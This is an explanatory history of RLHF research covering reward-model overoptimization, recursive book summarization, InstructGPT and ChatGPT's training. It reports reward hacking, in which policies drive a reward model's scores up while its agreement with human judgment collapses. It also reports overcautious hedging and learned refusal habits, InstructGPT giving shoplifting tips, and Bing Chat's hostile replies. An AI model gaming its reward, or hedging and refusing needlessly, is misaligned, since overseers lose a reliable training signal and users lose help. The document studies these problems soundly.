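A reward model is useful only as long as its scores match human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy could raise the scores before they stopped matching. They trained policies against one fixed reward model from the third generation, weakening the KL penalty each time, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

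The table shows how far the policies moved from the starting model. The last column gives the typical factor by which the policy was more likely than the starting model to pick each token it wrote, assuming the change is spread evenly over a 48-token summary.

| KL penalty (β) | KL divergence | Factor per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Weakest | 250 | About 180 |

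The researchers had shifted the reward scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, which let them convert a score into a predicted preference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a summary with a score of 2 should beat an average reference summary 88% of the time. With light training, the policies' scores rose and labelers liked their summaries more. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell. With the heaviest training, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

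The summaries from the policy with a divergence of 250 are barely English, though they still give the rough gist of the posts. One poster wrote that the fridge broke a month ago and the landlord hadn't repaired it. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Some other published examples use almost the same phrases about a stubborn person and a rejected compromise, whatever the post is about.

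Nobody had ever judged text like this, and the reward model failed on it, as the frozen Atari models of Ibarz and colleagues had in 2018. The game's score revealed the problem in Atari, but only people could detect it in summaries.

The effect doesn't depend on PPO or on learned rewards. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The starting model writes *N* summaries and a scoring rule keeps the best. As scoring rules, they compared their reward models with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Picking by ROUGE improved quality for a while, but quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

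The researchers trained the final policies with a β of 0.05, which kept the divergence at 18 for the small policy and 14 for the large one.

### From posts to books

After the 2020 paper, some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Others turned to tasks that people cannot usefully judge without help from AI systems. Christiano left OpenAI at the beginning of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had written DeepMind's proposal for recursive reward modeling, took over the team.

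In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose the task of summarizing whole books, mostly novels. They estimated that a labeler takes over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as judging or writing one summary of a short passage. In the time labelers spent on about 100,000 short tasks, they could have summarized at most 2,000 books.

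So they split the task into smaller ones. A program divides the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the same model summarizes. The process repeats until a single summary covers the book. An average book has about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and usually needs two more levels after that. To help the model follow the story, the program also gives it as many earlier summaries from the same level as fit into the 2,048 tokens it can read at once.

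OpenAI's online demo traced some older books through every stage. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives its word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, which is short enough to need one level fewer than most novels:

| Stage | Number of texts | Total words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The play | 1 | 25,433 |
| Summaries of passages | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

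A person judging the final summary reads the 692 words it summarizes, which is under 3% of the length of the play. They read about 830 words to judge one of the seven summaries at the middle level.

The final summary contains a bad mistake. In it, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he buys it for himself. The mistake probably comes from a line he speaks to the poison, "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee," which doesn't make clear on its own who will drink it. Once a lower-level summary contained the misreading, the model could not check it against the rest of the play.

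### How people trained the book model

Wu and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters. A single policy wrote the summaries at every level. Training followed the 2020 recipe, except that labelers wrote the example summaries for the supervised fine-tuning. The researchers again kept only the best of several reward models. The paper gives sizes only for the policies, but its settings follow those of 2020, so the reward models were probably as large as the policies.

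Labelers started at the bottom of the tree of summaries, with only the opening passages of each book, and moved on to a summary of summaries once the lower ones were reasonable. Later they worked on pieces from anywhere in the tree. When a piece came from a higher level, the best model available at the time had usually written the text they read. Each summary received its own reward, which did not depend on anything higher in the tree.

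At the bottom level, reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Labelers usually compared three summaries of each passage in all possible pairs, which cut the time per comparison, including reading, to about 1.8 minutes.

These timings let the team run the test that had been too expensive in 2020. Using the 6-billion-parameter model and only summaries of passages, it compared a policy trained entirely on written examples with one trained on half written examples and half comparisons. With 10,000 labels each, the two were about equal. With 20,000, the policy trained partly on comparisons was clearly better, and its labels had taken less time to collect. Written examples help a weak model most, and comparisons become the better use of people's time once the model is fairly good.

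### How good the book summaries were

The older books were probably in GPT-3's training data, so the researchers tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the reading site Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

The best 175-billion-parameter policy received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the average human-written summary received about a 6. On average, the policy's summaries were still much worse than people's. RLHF clearly beat supervised fine-tuning alone at this size, but its advantage was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models.

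A policy trained only on the opening section of each book, meaning its 10 to 13 passages and the one summary above them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last and most heavily trained 175-billion-parameter policy was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. So people's judgments of the tree's higher levels, where models helped them most, brought no measurable improvement.

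### Errors that build up

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single level. A mistake in a passage summary is passed into the text that the next summary compresses, and the model adds new mistakes at every level. If each of four levels has an independent 90% chance of preserving a fact, the fact reaches the final summary about two thirds of the time.

The 6-billion and 175-billion-parameter models both worked from only part of a book at a time. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary says he asks for "her hand in marriage". One summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, which received a 3, reports the death of the narrator's brother twice, under two names, and puts the first death three months after the family's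 move to America.

Labelers most often complained that the model mixed up characters. It also struggled to find the main point, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. An important theme can develop gradually over a novel, such as two people coming to resent each other. Each sign of it may be too minor to include in a passage summary, and then no later summary can recover the theme.

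The training could not fix these errors, because labelers judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized. A summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake therefore deserved a good score. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers and models look back at the original text, but their models couldn't read enough at once, and checking the original would have made the labelers' job harder. Labelers also agreed with each other less when the text being summarized was incoherent.

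The training procedure added another problem. In each round, the model learned to summarize text that an older model had written. As it improved, its own lower-level summaries changed, so at the higher levels it was reading text slightly different from what it had trained on.

The summaries also included knowledge from outside the tree. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. A good summary of a famous story is therefore weak evidence that the recursive method works, which is another reason to rely on the 2020 books.

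### Where amplification meets RLHF

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification, and also of recursive reward modeling. It is the closest thing to the prototype that Christiano had planned for 2018. Compared with the puzzles of that year, it changed some parts and kept others:

| | Amplification puzzles, 2018 | Book summaries, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who splits the task | A program | A program |
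| What copies of the model do | Answer subquestions | Write the lower summaries |
| Who supplies the signal | A program | People |
| How the model learns | By imitating the team's answers | By imitating people, then from a reward model |
| Can a program check the answer? | Yes | No |
| How the finished model does the whole task | In one step | By working through the tree again |

The work in the third and fourth rows combines the two lines of research. The book project added the learned reward function that the 2018 experiments had lacked, and trained it on human choices. Labelers could compare two summaries of a long section without having read the novel, because the model had already condensed that section. RLHF then used these comparisons to train the model.

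The book project lacked three parts of amplification. The first is learning how to split a task. The project had no counterpart to H′, the 2018 model that learned to ask subquestions, because cutting a text into pieces takes no judgment. Nobody decided whether a chapter raised a question worth asking of other parts of the book, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where finding the right parts is hard.

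The second is training on the whole tree at once, with questions of every size together, as amplification does in its basic form. Labeling instead started at the bottom of the tree and moved up. The researchers changed this schedule by intuition, and it may partly explain their trouble with the upper levels.

The last missing part is distillation, which here would mean training a single model to go straight from a book to its summary. In amplification, this step gives the next round a stronger helper. Without it, the finished system is always the same model, run about 220 times on an average novel. Wu and colleagues thought distillation would save little computing, since most of it goes into summarizing the passages, and it would have needed a model that could read far more than 2,048 tokens. Later models can read entire books, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at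 text summarization* describes, but a labeler who judges the summary against the book still has to spend 12 hours reading it.

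## InstructGPT: a smaller reward model trains a larger language model, 2022

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often responded to an instruction with more text of the same kind. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, the largest GPT-3 model replied with three more story assignments. InstructGPT, built from the same model, began telling the story. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced in January that the InstructGPT models were now the default in its paid API for developers. Ouyang and colleagues published the research paper in March. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train every InstructGPT model, including one with 175 billion parameters.

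### Prompts from customers

The researchers could collect Reddit posts for summaries, but they had no existing collection of instructions to a language model, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 prompts of that kind. The labelers therefore wrote the first ones. They made up their own tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that customers had described when they applied for access.

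OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on the labelers' prompts and example answers, without reinforcement learning, and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts directly to a model, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Most of the prompts for the later models came from there, so this early, weaker model's contribution to its successors' training was a supply of realistic questions.

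The researchers removed personal information, kept at most 200 prompts per customer, and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. About 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were general questions, 11% asked for ideas, 8% were chat, and only 4% asked for summaries. More than 96% were in English.

### About 40 contractors

The team hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates first took a test of how well they spotted offensive or otherwise sensitive text, how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Of the 19 labelers who filled in a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

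Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, close to the rate among researchers in the 2020 summary project, although the tasks were much more varied. To save money, usually only one labeler judged each comparison.

During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, so they told labelers to put those first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one labelers later used to judge the policies.

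### The three datasets

| Dataset | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total | What people added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

These are the training prompts. The researchers kept another 1,653, 17,887 and 16,185 prompts for checking the models during training. The first dataset contains fewer distinct tasks than training examples, because the researchers made several examples from each instruction that came with worked examples.

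Each ranking contains between six and 36 comparisons, so the 33,207 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million in total, before the researchers dropped ties. The final reward models for summaries had learned from 64,832 comparisons.

Comparisons from one ranking are closely related, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers first shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on each answer so many times that it overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then treated each ranking as one training example, in which the reward model scores each of the nine answers once and the loss is the average over all 36 pairs. This was faster, and the reward model became much better at predicting choices it had not been trained on.

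People did a large share of the judging for InstructGPT. They ranked between about 133,000 and 299,000 answers in the training set, while the reward model scored 256,000 answers in a full reinforcement learning run, or about eight for each prompt. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, people saw less than 1% of the policy's behavior. The reward model still saved a lot of labor, because the researchers could reuse it for every policy and trial run. They also used it to choose between versions of the supervised models.

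### What reinforcement learning damaged

The researchers trained the policies with PPO and a KL penalty, as in the summary work. The policies did better on customers' prompts but worse on several standard academic tests. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a safety method that made their models less capable.

To reduce the loss, the researchers mixed in some of the ordinary text on which GPT-3 had first trained. The policy then maximised

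$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi(z)\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, as in 2019. The second part rises as the policy gives *z*, a piece of the original training text, a higher probability. The researchers set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pieces of the original training text for every answer the policy wrote. They called this version PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally means the models trained this way.

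The table gives scores for the models with 175 billion parameters, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO-ptx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning with numbers in a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
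| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss, but scores on translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3's. Without worked examples, the SQuADv2 score was also lower, at 59.9 against GPT-3's 64.3. The researchers also tested a stronger KL penalty as an alternative. On the smallest policy, raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply.

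### What labelers preferred

In the main evaluation, labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with text that shows it how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening, and they chose the one that earned GPT-3's outputs the highest scores from the reward model. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 71% of the time.

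In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was not more capable, though. It scored 55.9 on HellaSwag, compared with 79.1 for GPT-3. The labelers were judging how well an answer served the customer, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. For example, when given a recipe and asked for a shopping list, it wrote out the baking time.

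The researchers checked two of the test's possible biases. Customers had written most of the prompts for an InstructGPT model, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The labelers might also have favoured a model trained on their own choices, but a second group, which had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups came from the same companies, and the researchers did not claim that the results would hold for the wider public.

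The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification and short questions, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts.

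### Truthfulness and toxicity

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine all three model sizes.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, is less clear. An automatic scoring model rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 as both true and informative, compared with 69% for InstructGPT. Two outside researchers, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gain. In the March paper, Ouyang and colleagues relied on human ratings for this claim and reported a rate "about twice" GPT-3's. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they wrote only that InstructGPT gave such answers "more often". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse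 than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, there was no difference. When the prompt asked for offensive text, the largest InstructGPT was more toxic, averaging 0.40 against GPT-3's 0.29 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave several suggestions. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

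### One reward model for three sizes of policy

| Policy | Reward model | Size of the reward model beside the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 4.6 times as large |
| 6 billion | 6 billion | The same |
| 175 billion | 6 billion | About one twenty-ninth |

Ouyang and colleagues confirm in their appendix that they trained a single reward model and used it for all the policies. The phrase "a weaker model trained a stronger one" therefore fits only the last row. The reward model was larger than the well-known 1.3-billion-parameter policy it was used to train.

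The researchers gave three reasons for stopping at 6 billion:

- **Cost.** PPO needs the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. Four models of 175 billion parameters would have 700 billion between them. With a small reward model and value function, the total falls to 362 billion.
- **Stability.** Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable, so they made a worse starting point for the value function.
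- **Comparison.** With the same reward model throughout, differences in the results are easier to attribute to the size of the policy.

They added that, in preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". This is the paper's only direct evidence on whether the smaller reward models weakened the final models, and they published no figures for it.

*WebGPT*, a parallel OpenAI project from the previous year, provides some indirect evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what they found. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and the final systems used reward models as large as their policies. The best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score. People preferred this to the same model's single answers 68% of the time, compared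 with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. They also preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.8. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters takes almost five doublings, which at that rate would add about 2 points. In the 2020 summary project, each doubling of size added 1.8 points, which would make the gain about 9. Both figures come from narrower tasks than InstructGPT's, so the accuracy InstructGPT lost by using a small reward model could be inside or outside that range.

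### Why a smaller reward model can improve a larger policy

The reward model only has to tell better answers from worse ones, among answers that the policy can already write.

Suppose a policy's answers are good 25% of the time. It writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks one. When only one is good, the reward model picks it 72% of the time. Both answers are good in 6.25% of cases and exactly one is good in 37.5%, so the chosen answer is good in 0.0625 + 0.375 × 0.72, or about 33%, of cases. If training then makes the policy's single answers good 33% of the time, repeating the process raises the rate to about 43%. PPO adjusts probabilities gradually instead of choosing between answers, but the effect is similar. The calculation doesn't depend on how well the reward model could write answers itself.

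The 72% is close to what the researchers measured. They split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could predict a labeler's choice roughly as well as another labeler could.

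Whether a larger reward model could have done much better depends on why labelers disagreed. If they all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, no model could exceed about 73% accuracy. If they were equally unsure about every pair, a model could average out their mistakes and reach about 84%.

The large policy also had most of its ability before the labelers and reward model were used to train it. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts, because the training used less than 2% of the computing and data that had gone into GPT-3. This would explain why InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages, such as French, and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either.

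Later experiments support the idea that a small model can carry judgments from a better source. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter model, which played the part of people. The policy's performance grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the policy may move from its starting model, measured by KL divergence. The same form fitted across model sizes. Extra comparisons soon bring little. While *M* is the limit, going from 30,000 to 60,000 raises the result by about 3%.

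### Where it should fail

By the same calculation, if the reward model prefers some kind of bad answer to a good one, and so picks correctly only 40% of the time, the share of good answers falls from 25% to about 21%, and more training lowers it further.

A large policy can make mistakes that a small reward model can't detect. For example, a reward model that has learned little chemistry may be unable to distinguish a false statement about an obscure reaction from a true one, and it will then score both by their style. Fixing this requires both a reward model large enough to learn the difference and labelers who catch the mistake. The InstructGPT labelers normally skipped prompts that needed expertise they didn't have.

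InstructGPT could hedge on simple questions, probably because of the labels. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned this from labelers, whom they had told to reward humility about what one knows.

The policy can also move too far from the answers that people judged, as it did in the summary project. The results were poor when the researchers set the KL penalty to zero.

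The evidence is mixed on whether a larger policy finds a reward model's weak points sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million, and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model in place of people. The larger policy gained less from training, but both did best at almost the same distance from their starting models, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was about the same for both. The larger policy was 500 times the size of its reward model, a much greater difference than InstructGPT's.

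The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gave different results. With a fixed reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked highest but began to decline after about 130 training steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. With a reward model that gave only its verdict, larger policies did better throughout. Another model's judgments again stood in for people's, and the researchers did not identify the cause of the early decline. Both studies used policies far smaller than 175 billion parameters, so neither shows how much room for error InstructGPT's small reward model left.

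### Which earlier work the team credited

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method followed the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues and the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues, and they applied the same three steps to a much wider range of tasks. They traced RLHF to work on robots and Atari games in 2017 and 2018. In its announcement, OpenAI cited the 2017 paper, the 2020 work on summaries and the 2021 book project, and called InstructGPT the first use of its alignment research in a product.

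Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF "an important building block" in amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, which are proposals for controlling AI systems more capable than people. They did not name any of the three as a source of their method.

According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models that customers received in January 2022 were updated versions of those in the paper. They were trained on the same human feedback, but by a "similar but slightly different" method that the company planned to describe later.

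## ChatGPT: what is known of its training

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) covered the training in three short paragraphs. The company wrote that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with small changes in how it collected the data. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and followed the usual three steps:

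1. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could consult suggestions that a model had written. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT examples into dialogues and added them to the new ones.
2. Trainers chatted with the chatbot. OpenAI picked one of its messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. Reward models learned from the rankings.
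3. OpenAI trained the policy against the reward models with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

Only about 8% of InstructGPT's prompts were chat. For ChatGPT, trainers could rank replies from any point in a conversation, so the reward models could learn what makes a good follow-up.

John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's creation, described its origins to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman had worked on WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with a web browser. The team saw that the next version should hold a conversation, because people usually want to ask follow-up questions and the system sometimes needs to ask what they meant. They spent most of 2022 on it. Browsing was one of the original features, but the team later played it down because GPT-3.5 already knew so much.

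For part of that year, the chatbot was a side project. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort went into the instruction-following models that developers used. After GPT-4 finished training in August, the company first fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Schulman's team later combined the instruction data with the chat data.

Schulman thought the chat format also made the labels better, because most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task, and it confused both the model and the people labeling its outputs.

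### What the trainers' rankings taught it

Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman and three colleagues for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. One of them, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that a large group of people had compared responses and that OpenAI merged all of this data into one training run. Much of what the raters looked for was the same as for InstructGPT, such as being helpful and truthful. The new criteria were that the chatbot should ask a question back when a request is unclear, say that it is an AI, and not claim abilities it lacks.

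According to Leike, ChatGPT learned to use the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" because raters ranked replies that contained it highly. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the phrase into the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that ChatGPT's habit of refusing requests also came from preference training.

In the launch post, OpenAI listed the same phrase and long-winded answers among the chatbot's faults. It attributed these faults to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimization, which Stiennon and colleagues had measured in summaries two years earlier.

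### Help from a model in writing the examples

The suggestions in the first step are the only case in the launch post where a model may have supplied text for people's example answers. They matter for the claim that simpler models trained a stronger one, because a model would have helped write the training examples as well as score them.

ChatGPT's training loosely resembled amplification, since in both a person writes an answer with a model's help and the next model learns to imitate it. But in amplification the person splits a hard question among several copies of the model, whereas ChatGPT's trainers were writing ordinary replies. OpenAI did not describe the model's suggestions as amplification.

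The model-written suggestions would have mattered little if trainers mostly wrote their own replies, but if trainers mostly pasted them in, then another model wrote most of the conversations ChatGPT first learned from, and people edited them.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

The launch post has no figures for the training data or the models. OpenAI did not say:

- which model wrote the suggestions, or how often trainers used them
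- which GPT-3.5 model it started from, or how large that model was
- how many reward models it trained, or how large they were
- how many trainers took part, how many conversations they wrote and how many replies they ranked
- how many rounds of training it ran
- whether it again mixed in ordinary text to protect the model's other skills, as it had for InstructGPT

OpenAI wrote "these reward models" in the post, which could mean a new reward model for each round or several models working together. It didn't specify which. In Arize's *New podcast on research behind ChatGPT*, InstructGPT's lead author, Long Ouyang, called the reward model "one very large neural network", but he was explaining InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters. We can't infer from his remark the number or size of ChatGPT's reward models, so we don't know whether they were smaller than the policy they trained.

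### The models between InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's customers used several models that had similar names but were trained very differently. OpenAI explained the differences in an index for researchers, which it later took down. A Chinese translation is still on cfanz.cn.

| Model | Base | What it learned from | Reinforcement learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Answers that people wrote | No |
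| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Answers that people wrote, and model answers that people rated 7 out of 7 | No |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | The same two kinds of answer | No |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Answers that people wrote, then a reward model's scores | Yes, PPO |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Dialogues and InstructGPT data, then reward models' scores | Yes, PPO |

OpenAI called the method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI fine-tuned the new model on answers people had written and on the best answers from all of its models. This is probably the "similar but slightly different" method the company had promised to describe when it launched InstructGPT.

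FeedME is closer to "a group of models trained another one" than anything OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT's training. A newer model learned directly from text that several models wrote, but people decided which answers were good enough. The index did not show how much each model contributed.

Whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. In the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person argued that it does if developers repeat it, because each round moves the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Another thought it was closer to imitation, because if every sufficiently good answer gets a 7, the model learns to write a typical 7 and isn't trained to prefer the best ones. A reward model can still score one excellent answer above another.

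### Habryka and Christiano on RLHF's share

Christiano wrote in that post, about two months after ChatGPT's release, that RLHF was not yet important commercially because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, said he was very confused by this. He wrote that ChatGPT had just succeeded and that "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF". He thought most of the success was due to RLHF and had not been bound to happen anyway. Apart from Anthropic, which shared many people with OpenAI's earlier team, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training.

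Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, while its earlier models were for developers. ChatGPT was also much easier to try, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a "very similar" effect.

Habryka doubted that anyone could easily produce such dialogues. He thought good supervised data would take much more work to collect and give developers less control over details, such as keeping the chatbot from making the controversial statements that had caused earlier chatbots to fail. Christiano answered that OpenAI had surely written supervised data for ChatGPT, as it had for InstructGPT, which the launch post confirms. He attributed the failure of earlier chatbots mainly to their much weaker underlying models.

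Habryka's statement about GPT-3 is too strong as it stands, because ChatGPT had a newer base model. The models in between allow a rough separation of the changes:

| Step | What changed | What people who used or built the models reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 | New base model and supervised fine-tuning | The biggest improvement, according to a commenter who worked with the models most days |
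| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | PPO with a reward model, and possibly different data | Real but modest gains, according to Christiano |
| text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT | Dialogue data, a chat window and free access | Fairly close if text-davinci-003 had a chat window, according to Schulman, but better at facts and at knowing its limits |

OpenAI introduced PPO at the second step, where reports of improvement are weakest. Its list of models, which dao-ai reproduces in Chinese, described text-davinci-002 as similar in ability to text-davinci-003 but trained without reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-003 came out a few days before ChatGPT and did not attract comparable attention. RLHF alone was evidently not enough to attract it, although text-davinci-003 had only been out for a few days and was meant for developers.

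This evidence favours Christiano, but most of it is people's impressions, and some users had different ones. One commenter had run small Turing tests to see whether text-davinci-002's dialogue could pass for a person's, and found the results unimpressive. On the day ChatGPT came out, the commenter quickly judged it much better at dialogue. Schulman told Heaven that scores on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially between the models". But those benchmarks use ordinary questions, so they are a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people try to make a chatbot misbehave.

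OpenAI's earlier projects on summaries and books provide better measurements of RLHF's effect, but on narrower tasks. In both, RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, at least when labels were plentiful. These results don't show whether the public would have noticed the difference in a chatbot.

### Bing Chat as a test

Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in early 2023, helped settle the question. The chatbot, also known by its internal name, Sydney, quickly became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was the difference between an "economically unviable" product like Bing Chat and a viable one like ChatGPT.

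Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Bing Chat badly, since it repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, Google's chatbot from early 2022, did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing Chat with supervised training alone, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

The comparison is hard to interpret even if Gwern's guess was right. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation models", which Microsoft had customized. Bing Chat also searched the web, so users could plant text online for it to find. Any of these differences could explain some of the trouble.

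One participant in the thread suggested, in what they called a "pretty uninformed" guess, that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good replies and more to prevent bad ones. This would fit the modest gains developers saw. It would also fit Habryka's emphasis on products, since a company's decision to release a chatbot depends heavily on how often it gives embarrassing replies.

### What the people who built it thought

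Schulman's view lies between the two. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning tools. He said one round of fine-tuning on human-written data would probably not have been enough. Without reinforcement learning, developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model was trained on the edited versions. That could have come "pretty close", he said, but would not have been easy.

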